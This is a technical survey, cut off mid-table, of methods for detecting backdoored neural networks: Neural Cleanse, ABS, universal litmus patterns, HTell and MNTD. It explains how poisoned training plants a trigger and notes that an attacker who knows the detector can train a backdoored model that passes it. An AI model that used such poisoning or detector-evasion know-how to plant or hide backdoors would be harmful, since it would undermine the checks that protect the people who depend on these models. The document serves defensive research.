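# Detecting backdoored neural networks without reconstructing the trigger

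## Backdoored models and detection by trigger reconstruction

A backdoor, also called a Trojan, is a hidden behaviour planted in a machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. For example, a backdoored image classifier can label ordinary photographs as accurately as a clean one, but give the label its attacker chose when a photograph contains a small yellow square. Researchers first demonstrated the attack on image classifiers in 2017 and have since planted backdoors in language models, object detectors and game-playing agents.

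Training a neural network is expensive, so many users pay someone else to do it or download a finished model and adapt it. This exposes them to backdoors, which ordinary testing will not reveal. The detectors with the best record search for the trigger, which is known as trigger reconstruction or inversion. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US government's TrojAI programme, calls this arguably the most successful approach in the detection contests that the programme ran from 2020. Other detectors try to determine whether a model is backdoored without recovering the trigger. They borrow heavily from reconstruction, and their designers usually compare them with it.

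### How training plants a backdoor

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the basic attack. The attacker copies some of the training images, pastes the trigger onto the copies, changes their labels to a chosen target class, and trains the network on the mixture in the usual way. The trigger predicts the label of the altered images better than anything else in them, so the network learns it as a feature of the target class. The network still learns what it would have learned anyway from the other images.

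Gu and colleagues first tested backdoors on handwritten digits, using a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger. They tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points over an honestly trained network, and in some cases fell slightly, while the attack succeeded on more than 99.9 per cent of digits with the bright pixel. They then tested American traffic signs, using as the trigger a sticker about the size of a Post-it note that showed a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. The backdoored detectors classified more than 90 per cent of stickered stop signs as speed limits. Their average accuracy on clean signs was between 87.1 and 90.2 per cent, compared with 90.0 per cent for the honestly trained model. When the team stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office, the backdoored model classified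 it as a speed limit with 95 per cent confidence.

High accuracy on clean images does not show that a model is free of backdoors. In the threat model of Gu and colleagues, the user holds back some validation images and accepts the model only if its accuracy on them reaches a target. These images resemble the inputs the user expects, and the attacker has chosen a trigger that does not appear in them. Testing on more clean images would only measure the same harmless behaviour more precisely. Retraining does not reliably remove the backdoor either. After the team retrained the upper layers of a backdoored network for American traffic signs on clean Swedish signs, it scored 74.9 per cent on clean images and 61.6 per cent on images with the trigger.

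Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the traffic-sign network's last convolutional layer that fired only when the trigger was present. But they found them by comparing the network's activity on clean and triggered images, which requires already knowing the trigger.

The defender has a trained model and perhaps a few clean images. She has no poisoned data and does not know the trigger, the target class, or whether the model has a backdoor at all. The attacker can change the training data and settings freely, or even set the weights by hand, as long as he keeps the architecture the user specified. His backdoor can be universal, sending triggered inputs of every class to the target class, or label-specific, affecting only triggered inputs from a chosen victim class.

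Published detectors differ in how far they relax these conditions. Some need thousands of clean images, and some need one per class. Others need a collection of models labelled clean or backdoored, from which they learn to tell the two apart. TrojAI's early image rounds each supplied about a thousand such models, but Reese and colleagues report that contestants in some later rounds got one clean model and one backdoored one.

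### Neural Cleanse

*Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, introduced the method that most later work starts from. It exploits the shortcut that a universal backdoor creates. Making a clean model assign an arbitrary image to, say, class 7 requires changing much of the image. If class 7 is the target of a backdoor, a change no bigger than the trigger is enough for any image. The defender can therefore measure, for each class, the smallest change that moves all images into it, and look for a class where that change is suspiciously small.

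The change has two parts. A pattern Δ gives the colour of each pixel, and a mask m gives, for each pixel, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the pattern replaces the original image x:

$$x' = (1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\Delta$$

For a candidate target class t, the defender then solves

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \sum_{x\in X}\ell\big(t, f(x')\big) + \lambda\,\lVert m\rVert_1$$

where X is the set of clean images, f is the model and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the model assigns x′ to class t with confidence. The second term adds up the values of the mask and so penalises large triggers. Wang and colleagues adjust the weight λ as the search goes on, so that the final pattern still flips more than 99 per cent of the images. A model with N classes yields N masks, and the defender compares their sizes.

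The sizes are compared using the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the sizes from their median. A class's anomaly index is the distance of its size from the median, divided by 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation. The constant makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations if the sizes follow a normal distribution. A class with an index above 2 is an outlier, but only outliers below the median count as evidence of a backdoor.

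Suppose a six-class model gives mask sizes of 20, 95, 98, 100, 102 and 105. The median is 99, and the distances from it are 79, 4, 1, 1, 3 and 6, with a median of 3.5. The first class therefore has an index of 79 / (1.4826 × 3.5), or about 15, and no other class exceeds 1.2. With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, the first class would be only about two standard deviations from the mean, because its extreme value pulls the mean towards it and inflates the standard deviation. The median is much less affected as long as most classes are clean, which Wang and colleagues assume.

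They tried the test on six backdoored models. Four were their own, made with the *BadNets* recipe, and two were face recognisers from a different attack, in which the trigger is designed to activate particular neurons. All six had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts all stayed below 2. The test was less reliable at identifying the target class. In a face recogniser with 1,283 classes, it flagged the true target and 23 clean classes. With so many classes, a threshold that suits a single class can produce many false positives: if mask sizes were normally distributed, about 29 of 1,283 clean classes would fall below it by chance. The distribution is evidently not quite normal, since the test flagged nothing in the clean version of the same model.

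The search returns a trigger, but not necessarily the attacker's. In the four *BadNets* models, the reconstructed pattern was in the same corner as the planted one and somewhat smaller, or in one case much smaller (a mask size of 171, compared with 576). In the other two models, it appeared elsewhere in the image and looked nothing like the original, and in one of them its mask size was 311, compared with 3,481. These patterns still worked and activated the same internal neurons as the originals. A working trigger is enough for detection, because the defender wants to know whether a shortcut exists.

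The method's weaknesses, including its long running time, shaped nearly all later work. Scanning the 1,283-class model took 5.2 hours on a single graphics card, which Wang and colleagues cut to 1.3 hours by stopping early and pursuing only the most promising classes. Scanning for label-specific backdoors takes far longer, because the defender must search every pair of victim and target class. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, found that the method could not finish scanning a 23-class TrojAI model, which has 506 such pairs, in 15 hours. With early stopping, it averaged only 58 per cent accuracy over the first four TrojAI rounds, because the true target class often looks unpromising at first.

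The search can also give the wrong answer. Tao, Shen and colleagues, in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, attribute this to the objective multiplying the mask by the pattern, which creates many local optima where the optimiser can get stuck before finding the smallest trigger. The search also assumes that triggers are small, which may not be true. In experiments on small colour photographs, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *ABS*, found that Neural Cleanse caught every trigger covering up to 4 per cent of the image and none covering more than 6 per cent. At 6 per cent, reducing the number of clean images from 50,000 to ten lowered its detection rate from about 67 to 20 per cent. It missed most triggers that recolour the whole picture, as a photo filter does, because no fixed patch of pixels reproduces them.

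### ABS: looking inside first

Liu and colleagues' remedy, artificial brain stimulation (ABS), uses the model's internal neurons to guide the search. The defender runs a clean image through the model, picks one internal neuron, and varies its activation while holding the rest of its layer fixed and recording the output for every class. At some activation level, a neuron that carries a backdoor should raise the output for the same class far above the others regardless of the starting image, so one image per class can be enough.

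Ordinary neurons that detect a strong feature of some class can behave the same way. ABS therefore has a second stage, which uses trigger reconstruction. It searches for an input pattern that drives the suspect neuron into the critical range, and reports a backdoor only if that pattern makes the model assign clean images to the expected class. In tests on 177 backdoored and 144 clean models, Liu and colleagues detected over 90 per cent of the backdoors in most settings, including some with simple filter triggers.

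ABS assumes that stimulating a single neuron will expose the backdoor and that the defender can identify that neuron. Shen and colleagues describe a TrojAI model in which the compromised neuron ranked 134th among the suspects, while ABS examined only the top ten. They measured ABS's average accuracy over the first four TrojAI rounds at 69 per cent. As with Neural Cleanse, later work kept the idea and tried to improve how candidates are selected.

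### Four patterns that look alike

Wang and colleagues separated backdoors from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that an honest model misclassifies them, partly on the ground that an adversarial change works on one image only. That line had already blurred. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, had shown that one small change can fool a clean network on most images. Formally, a universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) for a classifier k is a vector v that meets two conditions:

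$$\lVert v\rVert_p \le \xi \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr_{x}\big[k(x+v)\neq k(x)\big]\ \ge\ 1-\delta$$

The bound ξ keeps the change faint, and 1 − δ is the required fooling rate. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues find v by going through a set of images. Whenever the current v fails on an image, they add the smallest extra change that carries the image across the classifier's decision boundary, then shrink the result back within ξ. On six standard networks, with no pixel value changed by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255, the perturbations fooled the networks on between 78 and 94 per cent of unseen images. The networks assigned most of the misclassified images to a few dominant classes. A clean network can thus have something like a target class, which makes it difficult to recognise a backdoor by how easily a model is fooled.

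*Universal Litmus Patterns Revealing Backdoor Attacks in CNNs* (Kolouri, 2020) introduced the last of the four, the litmus pattern. It is a whole input image and doesn't have to cause a misclassification.

| Pattern | Where it comes from | How one uses it | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted trigger | The attacker chooses it and trains the model to respond | Stamped on an input to get the target class | Only the attacker's wish to stay unnoticed |
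| Reconstructed trigger | The defender optimises it on one finished model | Stamped on clean images to see whether they flip to one class | Few pixels, each free to change completely |
| UAP | Anyone can optimise it on one finished model, clean or not | Added to an image to get any wrong class | Every pixel may change, but only slightly |
| Litmus pattern | The defender optimises it over many models labelled clean or backdoored | Fed in alone; a classifier reads the model's outputs | The range of valid pixel values |

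Limiting how many pixels a pattern changes gives different results in practice from limiting how much it changes each pixel. Tao and colleagues searched a clean ImageNet classifier for a single pattern that would make it classify sea turtles as kangaroos. An adapted UAP altered about 50,000 pixels and worked on 2 per cent of unseen turtle images. Neural Cleanse altered 27,000 pixels and worked on 28 per cent, while their own improved search altered 822 and worked on 70 per cent. Such patterns in models without a planted backdoor are often called natural triggers, and they are a persistent source of false alarms for trigger reconstruction too.

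### How to score a detector

Most detectors return a number, the supposed probability that a model has a backdoor. TrojAI at first scored these numbers by cross-entropy. If y is 1 for a backdoored model and 0 for a clean one, and p is the detector's answer, the loss on that model is

$$-\big[\,y\ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\,\big]$$

averaged over all models, with lower values better. An answer of 0.5 costs 0.69 whatever the truth. An answer of 0.9 for a clean model costs 2.3, and an answer of exactly 1 costs infinitely much. Reese and colleagues recount that early detectors were often right about which models were backdoored but poor at stating how sure they were, and that teams spent much of their time on calibration and learned to clip their answers away from 0 and 1. The programme later made AUC its main measure.

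AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because AUC depends only on the ranking, a detector that gives every backdoored model 0.52 and every clean one 0.51 has a perfect AUC. Yet its cross-entropy on an equal mix of backdoored and clean models is 0.68, hardly better than answering 0.5 every time. The two measures can therefore rank the same detectors differently, and results in one can't be converted into the other.

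Neither shows how many alarms will be false. About half of TrojAI's models had backdoors, and the share in a public repository is presumably far smaller. If ten of 1,000 models are backdoored, a detector that catches 90 per cent of backdoors and wrongly flags 10 per cent of clean models will raise 108 alarms, 99 of them false. Reese and colleagues call false positives a major issue even on their balanced sets. Instead of backdoors, some detectors were picking up classes that a badly trained model confuses anyway, and others were finding adversarial examples. The evaluators responded by making the test models as accurate and as resistant to adversarial examples as they reasonably could, so contest results may overstate how well a detector will work on carelessly trained models.

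### Detectors that do without reconstruction

The alternatives differ in what they take from the suspect model. With trained probes, the defender feeds the model a fixed set of inputs, such as litmus patterns, and passes its raw output scores (logits) to a second classifier trained on many labelled models. With perturbation fingerprints, she computes a UAP or similar perturbation for the suspect model and judges the model by the perturbation's properties, such as its size or which classes it moves images into. Feature comparison uses the model's hidden layers. *Trojan Attacks and Defenses on Deep Neural Networks*, a Purdue University dissertation that also presents the neuron-stimulation method, describes how to tell an injected trigger from natural features by comparing internal features between classes. The main system of this type takes reconstructed triggers as input, so it mostly supplements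 reconstruction rather than replacing it.

All of these methods run the model on some input, whereas weight analysis computes statistics from the parameters alone and checks them for anomalies. Reese and colleagues found that it was fast and worked best on small models when a reference set of labelled models was available, but that it was much weaker on large models. Trained probes also need labelled models, although they do not examine the weights.

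## Universal Litmus Patterns: input images trained to expose backdoors

Neural Cleanse and its successors run a new search for every suspect model. In *Universal Litmus Patterns*, Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2019) did most of the computation in advance. They trained a large collection of clean and backdoored models, then optimised a handful of images until a simple classifier could tell the two kinds apart by their outputs on those images. To test a new model, a defender feeds it the same images and passes the model's logits to the classifier, which returns the probability of a backdoor. The test doesn't identify the trigger, the victim class or the target class, but it takes a fraction of a second and requires no clean images or access to the model's weights.

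The paper appeared in 2020 at CVPR, a computer-vision conference. It uses label-specific backdoors, which take the longest to find by trigger reconstruction. Each backdoored model has one trigger, one victim class and one target class.

### Training the patterns and the classifier together

Kolouri and colleagues describe a model by its logits on M fixed images, the Universal Litmus Patterns (ULPs). Networks for the same task each return one logit per class, so these logits give a backdoor-detecting classifier the fixed-length input it needs. The weights would not work as directly, because the networks can differ in depth and number of neurons.

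Call the labelled models f₁ to f_N, and let c_n be 1 if model n has a backdoor and 0 if it is clean. The patterns z₁ to z_M and the classifier h come out of a single optimisation:

$$\min_{z,h}\ \sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\Big(h\big(g(f_n(z_1),\dots,f_n(z_M))\big),\,c_n\Big)+\lambda\sum_{m=1}^{M}R(z_m)$$

Here f_n(z_m) is the list of logits that model n returns for pattern m, and g combines the M lists into one. The classifier h turns the combined list into a probability, and the loss ℒ is small when that probability agrees with the label. The term R, weighted by λ, penalises implausible patterns.

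For g, Kolouri and colleagues simply put the lists end to end. They also tried averaging the logits over the patterns, and taking the largest logit for each class, but neither did better. Their h is a softmax classifier, which for two outcomes amounts to logistic regression:

$$p=\sigma\Big(b+\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_{mk}\,f(z_m)_k\Big)$$

It multiplies each of the K logits for each pattern by its own weight, adds the results and a constant b, and maps the total to a value between 0 and 1 with the function σ.

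At each training step, a labelled model processes the patterns, and the classifier estimates the probability that the model has a backdoor. Backpropagation through the model then computes how a small change to each pixel would affect the loss, and the optimiser adjusts the pixels and the classifier's weights together. The labelled models stay fixed. Neural Cleanse uses the same kind of calculation to find one pattern that makes a single model misclassify many images, whereas litmus patterns must help the classifier detect backdoors across many models.

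On CIFAR10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, Kolouri and colleagues fitted ten patterns, with 30,720 adjustable pixel values in total, to 800 labelled models. With so many values to adjust, the optimiser might find patterns that separate those 800 models by accident but fail on new ones. The researchers took two precautions against this.

One precaution is the penalty R, the total variation of the pattern, which is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of six pixels with values 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1, while 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 has 5. R therefore penalizes speckle more than flat patches with sharp edges. The other precaution is dropout, which switches off a random selection of a model's neurons during each pass. Training sets for image classifiers are often enlarged by flipping or rotating the images, but there was no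 established way to do this for a training set of models. With dropout, each labelled model behaves a little differently every time, as if the collection contained more architectures than it does. Kolouri and colleagues don't report how much either precaution helped.

### From 43 traffic signs to 430 numbers

GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, has 43 classes. With ten patterns, each model is represented by a list of 430 numbers, and the classifier learns a weight for each number.

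A detector built this way fits only one task. A model that recognises 44 signs instead of 43 produces 440 numbers, and the classifier has no weights for ten of them. If a model recognises the same 43 signs but lists them in a different order, the classifier will apply the weight for one sign to another. Averaging over the patterns would shorten the list to 43 numbers without solving either problem. The suspect model must also accept images of the patterns' size and colour format.

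For each new set of classes, the defender must train a new collection of clean and backdoored models, which requires suitable training images for the same task. Kolouri and colleagues list not needing the training data as an advantage of their method, but this applies only to the suspect model's own data and to the scan itself. The defender also has to guess what kinds of backdoor attackers will use, since the patterns are trained on the backdoors she plants.

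### Results on four datasets

Kolouri and colleagues report training about 2,000 models per dataset, half of them backdoored, though some collections were smaller. For handwritten digits (MNIST), they trained 900 clean models and 900 backdoored ones, ten for each of the 90 pairs of victim and target class. For CIFAR10, they trained 500 of each kind. GTSRB had two collections of 2,000, one of VGG networks and one of ResNets. Tiny-ImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes, had one collection of 2,000.

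They made 20 small square triggers, 7 by 7 pixels for Tiny-ImageNet and 5 by 5 for the other datasets. Ten were used in the training models and the other ten in the test models, so a detector that had only memorised its training triggers would fail. On GTSRB and Tiny-ImageNet, the test models also used new pairs of victim and target class. However many models were used for training, the patterns were trained on only ten triggers, all small patches of the same general type as the test triggers.

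They compared the patterns with two alternatives. One replaces them with images of random noise but trains the same classifier on the logits, which shows how much the optimisation of the images contributes. The other is a simplified version of Neural Cleanse. The scores are AUCs:

| Models | Noise, 1 image | Noise, 5 | Noise, 10 | Simplified Neural Cleanse | ULP, 1 pattern | ULP, 5 | ULP, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
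| MNIST, VGG type | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR10, VGG type | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| GTSRB, VGG type | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| GTSRB, ResNet type | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.58 | not run | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet type | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.54 | not run | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

With five or ten patterns, the method beats both alternatives on every dataset where Kolouri and colleagues compared them. Outside MNIST, noise inputs do about as well as guessing, so optimising the patterns matters.

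Results with a single pattern are much weaker. On the ResNet models for traffic signs, one pattern scores 0.55, slightly worse than a single noise image, while five patterns score 0.96. On the VGG models, one pattern scores about the same as the simplified Neural Cleanse. Tiny-ImageNet is the only dataset where one pattern scores far higher than noise.

One noise image, one litmus pattern and the simplified Neural Cleanse all score 0.94 on MNIST, so a near-perfect result there is weak evidence of how well a detector will do on other datasets. Noise does worse as the defender adds images. With ten images, the classifier has to learn 100 weights instead of ten from the same 900 models, so it may be overfitting. Alternatively, the single noise image may have scored well by luck. Overfitting could also explain why ten patterns do slightly worse than five on Tiny-ImageNet, where ten patterns produce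 2,000 numbers per model, but the difference is only 0.02 and may be due to chance.

The published table gives one figure per cell and doesn't show how much the results vary between runs. Hussein, Janakiraman and AbdAlmageed (2023), in *TRIGS*, trained ten new sets of patterns with the released code and models and got an average AUC of only 0.64 on CIFAR10 and 0.74 on Tiny-ImageNet.

AUC also doesn't measure how well the threshold was chosen. The 2019 preprint by Kolouri and colleagues reports that five patterns classified only 74.5 per cent of the CIFAR10 test models correctly, although their AUC was 0.99. The published paper omits the accuracy figure. If both figures are right, the detector ranked the models almost perfectly but used a poor threshold to separate clean models from backdoored ones. On a test set that is half clean, catching nearly every backdoor but also flagging half the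 clean models would give this accuracy. For GTSRB, the preprint reports an accuracy of 84.6 per cent with ten patterns. A defender with a single model to check depends on the threshold because she has no other models to rank it against.

Most of these backdoors were also strong, because Kolouri and colleagues by default used one poisoned image for every two clean ones. The Neural Cleanse experiments used training data that was 10 to 20 per cent poisoned. Kolouri and colleagues repeated the MNIST experiment with weaker poisoning, down to one poisoned image per hundred clean ones. Five litmus patterns scored above 95 per cent at every ratio, while five noise images fell to almost 60 per cent at the lowest.

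### New architectures and trigger sizes

A defender rarely knows exactly how a suspect network is built. To find out how much this matters, Kolouri and colleagues took patterns they had trained on one fixed traffic-sign network and tested them on networks with randomly varied designs. They built 600 VGG-type networks that varied in depth, number of convolutional filters and size of the final layers, and 400 ResNet-type networks that varied in depth and number of filters. Half of each group had backdoors.

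The patterns still worked on networks with randomly varied architectures, as long as these were of the type the patterns were trained on. They also worked across types, from VGG to ResNet and the reverse, but less well, and Kolouri and colleagues advise training them on the type of network the defender expects to scan. This is good evidence that the patterns don't depend on the details of one network. But all the networks classified the same 43 signs, so the results don't show whether the patterns would work on networks trained for a different task.

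Changing the size of the trigger lowered the AUC more. Five patterns trained on traffic-sign models with 7-by-7 triggers had an AUC of 0.83 on models with 5-by-5 triggers, and 0.80 when the sizes were swapped. In the main experiments on the same signs, five patterns had scored 0.88 or 0.96, depending on the network. The AUC therefore fell by between 0.05 and 0.16, even though both triggers were square patches that covered a small part of the sign and differed by only two pixels a side. A trigger of another kind, such as a photo filter or a faint pattern over the whole image, could lower it much further, but Kolouri and colleagues didn't test any. In the preprint, they left for future work the question of how much triggers can differ before the method fails.

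An attacker with full access to the patterns and the classifier can train a backdoored model that passes the test. Kolouri and colleagues reply that attackers will often lack this access. They also report that the outputs of models trained this way still differed enough from those of clean models for a more complex classifier to catch them.

### The comparison with Neural Cleanse

The Neural Cleanse column reports results for a modified version of the method that Wang and colleagues published. The published method runs one search per class and compares the sizes of the resulting masks. Kolouri and colleagues instead ran a search for each pair of victim and target classes, looking for a patch that would move images from the first to the second. They gave the search the trigger's true size and dropped the mask penalty, arguing that the penalty can't stop a pattern from spreading over the image.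 They used the loss of the most successful pair as the model's score.

Some of these changes help the baseline. Searching pairs is the right approach to label-specific backdoors, and Wang and colleagues propose it themselves but tested it on only one MNIST backdoor. Knowing the trigger's size is an advantage no real defender has.

The change of score probably hurts the simplified version of Neural Cleanse. The original compares the classes within a model, so it does not flag a model in which every class is easy to reach. The simplified version compares the easiest pair of classes in one model with the easiest pair in another, so a clean model can look backdoored if it confuses just one pair. Such pairs are not rare. Several German speed-limit signs differ only in their digits, and CIFAR10 contains both cats and dogs.

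The models' low accuracy may be part of the reason why trigger reconstruction scored only 0.59 on CIFAR10. The backdoored CIFAR10 models had an average accuracy of 79.5 per cent on clean images, and the Tiny-ImageNet models 45.1 per cent. Kolouri and colleagues describe their networks as close to the state of the art, but standard networks were already well above 90 per cent on CIFAR10. In TrojAI, false alarms often came from classes that a badly trained model confuses. Models of this quality may therefore put trigger reconstruction at a disadvantage.

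Hussein and colleagues also ran K-Arm, a better reconstruction method that divides its computation among the most promising pairs of classes, on the released models. It did not do much better, averaging 0.68 on CIFAR10 and 0.65 on Tiny-ImageNet, so the simplification of Neural Cleanse can't fully explain its low score. These models seem hard for trigger reconstruction in general, but it isn't known whether the cause is their low accuracy, their label-specific backdoors or the small triggers.

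### What the speed advantage leaves out

On one graphics card, ten litmus patterns scan a traffic-sign model in about 20 milliseconds, while the simplified Neural Cleanse takes about 30 minutes. Kolouri and colleagues' claim that Neural Cleanse is 90,000 times slower comes from this comparison. It is about 18,000 times slower on MNIST (3 minutes against 10 milliseconds) and 13,000 times slower on CIFAR10 (4 minutes against 18 milliseconds).

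The baseline's running time grows with the number of classes because it searches every ordered pair of them. There are 90 pairs among ten classes and 1,806 among the 43 traffic-sign classes, where the search took about one second per pair. Tiny-ImageNet has 39,800 pairs, which would take 11 hours per model at the same rate, and Kolouri and colleagues did not run the baseline on it because of the computation required. Each litmus pattern needs only one pass through the network, regardless of the number of classes.

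Half an hour is a reasonable estimate for reconstruction. Wang and colleagues needed 14.6 seconds per class for their face recogniser, and at that rate the ordinary search over 43 classes would take about ten minutes. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Neural Cleanse took about 70 minutes per traffic-sign model on newer hardware. Wang and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, searching for label-specific backdoors by repeatedly dividing the classes into groups instead of trying every pair. They estimate this would multiply the computation for the ordinary per-class search by the logarithm of the number of classes, whereas trying every pair multiplies it by the number of classes.

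The 20 milliseconds, however, cover only the last step, after the labelled models have been trained and the patterns optimised. For each traffic-sign detector, Kolouri and colleagues trained 1,000 models to learn from and another 1,000 to test on. They don't report how long this took, but if one model takes ten minutes to train, the first 1,000 take about a week on a single graphics card. The simplified Neural Cleanse could have scanned 333 suspect models in that time. Litmus patterns would save time only from about the 334th suspect onwards, and all the suspects would have to recognise the same 43 signs.

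Reconstruction takes less computation when there is only a single downloaded model to check. Litmus patterns suit an organisation that receives many models for one fixed task, such as a company that buys traffic-sign recognisers from many suppliers. Kolouri and colleagues had a similar purpose in mind, which was to identify untrustworthy suppliers on a large scale. Litmus patterns are also more practical if somebody else trains the models needed to develop them, as TrojAI did for its contestants.

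### Why the patterns work

Kolouri and colleagues' intuition is that a convolutional network recognises an object by combinations of features, largely regardless of where they appear in the image, and that a backdoored network has learned the trigger as a key feature of some class. They suggest that the optimisation turns each pattern into a collection of many different triggers. A backdoored network is then likely to respond to the pattern because part of it resembles the network's own trigger, while a clean network is unlikely to respond.

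This explanation fits several of the results. The patterns work on triggers that weren't used to train them, as expected if they contain many different small shapes. Using several patterns works better than using one, since together they can hold more shapes. Changing the trigger's size lowers the score, which is also expected if a pattern has to resemble the trigger.

The noise image on MNIST is harder to explain this way. The MNIST triggers are 5-by-5 squares of black and white pixels, which can be arranged in about 33.5 million ways. A digit image has 576 places for such a square, so a random image, even with every pixel rounded to black or white, has only about one chance in 58,000 of containing a given trigger. Yet a single noise image separated the two kinds of model with an AUC of 0.94. Heavy poisoning apparently changed how the networks respond to inputs that contain no trigger. With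 very little poisoning, this side effect mostly disappeared and the litmus patterns still worked, so they must rely on something more specific than noise does. That could be a resemblance to the trigger or a subtler version of the same side effect.

Another difficulty is that, according to Kolouri and colleagues, these networks learn to combine the trigger with features of the victim class. A collection of triggers without a stop sign should then have little effect on a backdoor that makes the network classify stop signs as speed limits. Perhaps the networks learned a looser rule than the attacker intended and respond to the trigger alone. Training on the poisoned data does not penalize this, since the trigger never appears on images that keep their correct label.

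The classifier also limits what the patterns can do. It only adds up weighted logits, so it can't directly detect that one class, whichever it is, stands out from the others. If a trigger hidden in a pattern raises the target class's logit, the classifier can detect this only to the extent that the weighted total changes, and the total has to move in the same direction whatever the target class is. Kolouri and colleagues could have tested their explanation by checking whether a pattern raises the target class's logit in backdoored models, or by searching the patterns for the training triggers. They publish pictures of the patterns but report neither test.

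Yu and colleagues propose a different mechanism, which does not require the inputs to resemble the trigger. They argue that planting a backdoor enlarges the region the network assigns to the target class, so arbitrary inputs fall into it more often. Their detector, HTell, feeds random numbers straight into the head, the last few layers that turn internal features into class scores, and averages the probability each class receives. If the highest average exceeds a threshold, HTell classifies the model as backdoored and that class as the target. In their own tests on 4,850 backdoored and 426 clean models, it identified 99 per cent of the backdoors, wrongly flagged 2.1 per cent of the clean models, and took about 13 milliseconds per model.

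If enlarged target regions are common, they could explain why noise works on MNIST. On harder datasets, the earlier layers may transform a noise image into features that miss the enlarged region. That would explain why noise works when Yu and colleagues insert it near the output but fails when Kolouri and colleagues use it as an input image. But most of the backdoors in HTell's tests affect every class, and a backdoor with a single victim class may enlarge the target region much less. Unlike litmus patterns, HTell also needs access to the model's internals. It still needs labelled models too. Yu and colleagues used 85 clean and 485 backdoored models to choose the type of random numbers, the statistic and the threshold for each architecture.

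## Meta-classifiers with learned queries and the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge

Kolouri and colleagues trained their litmus patterns on ten small square triggers. In *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019) instead drew a new random trigger for every backdoored model they trained, hoping to catch attacks they had not foreseen. Their detector, Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), jointly optimises a set of inputs, called queries, and a meta-classifier that takes a description of a whole model and predicts whether the model is clean or backdoored.

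### Random backdoors for the reference models

Xu and colleagues assume that the defender has some clean data for the suspect model's task, but too little to train a good model. In their experiments, the attacker trains on half of a standard dataset, and the defender has a separate 2 per cent of it. She trains thousands of reference models on this data, and they are often poor. On CIFAR10, the clean reference models reach 39 per cent accuracy, compared with 61 per cent for the clean suspect models. This matters little as long as a backdoor changes the outputs of poor and good models in similar ways.

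To plant a backdoor in a reference model, she alters some of the inputs and relabels them as the target class:

$$x'=(1-m)\cdot x+m\cdot\big((1-\alpha)\,t+\alpha x\big)$$

The mask m is 1 where the trigger covers the input x and 0 elsewhere, t is the pattern, and α is its transparency. When α is 0, the pattern replaces whatever it covers. When m is 1 everywhere and α is close to 1, the pattern is faintly visible across the whole image. Neural Cleanse uses nearly the same formula but searches for the mask and pattern, while here the defender draws them at random.

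For images, four out of five triggers are randomly placed squares, two to five pixels on a side, and the rest cover the whole image. The defender also picks at random the target class and the number of poisoned images, which is between 5 and 50 per cent of the clean set. Xu and colleagues call this sampling method jumbo learning. For each task, they used it to train 2,048 backdoored models, and they also trained 2,048 clean ones.

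### Tuning the queries

Each reference model f_i processes k queries x₁ to x_k (ten in the experiments). As with litmus patterns, the defender puts its outputs end to end in a list, R_i. The meta-classifier, a two-layer neural network with weights θ, turns the list into a score. The defender then solves

$$\min_{x_1,\dots,x_k,\;\theta}\ \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(\mathrm{META}(R_i;\theta),\,b_i\big)$$

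where b_i is 1 for a backdoored model and 0 for a clean one. The queries start as random noise, and the optimiser adjusts them along with θ. A suspect model only has to return its class probabilities for the finished queries. Text is an exception, because an optimiser can't change words gradually. Xu and colleagues therefore tune the numerical vectors that represent words inside the model, and the defender needs access to the layer that receives them.

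They also tried a one-class version, which uses only clean reference models and makes no assumption about attacks. If s_i is the meta-classifier's score for clean model i, out of N, the objective is

$$\min_{x_1,\dots,x_k,\;\theta,\;\rho}\ \tfrac12\,\ell_2(\theta)+\frac{1}{\nu N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max(0,\rho-s_i)-\rho$$

The term ℓ₂(θ) keeps the weights small, the middle term penalises every clean model that scores below the threshold ρ, and the last term pushes ρ up. The parameter ν sets the balance between the last two terms. A suspect model that scores well below the clean models probably differs from them.

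### Results against Neural Cleanse

Xu and colleagues tested MNTD on digits, small photographs, spoken commands, household and business electricity records, and film reviews. For each kind of trigger they used 256 backdoored suspects, along with 256 clean ones for each task. The scores are AUCs:

| Task and trigger | Neural Cleanse | MNTD, one-class | MNTD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, patch | 0.92 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
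| MNIST, whole image | 0.90 | 0.50 or less | 1.00 |
| CIFAR10, patch | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR10, whole image | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| Spoken commands, short sound | 0.91 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Spoken commands, whole recording | 0.97 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Electricity use, a few hours | cannot run | 0.94 | 0.98 |
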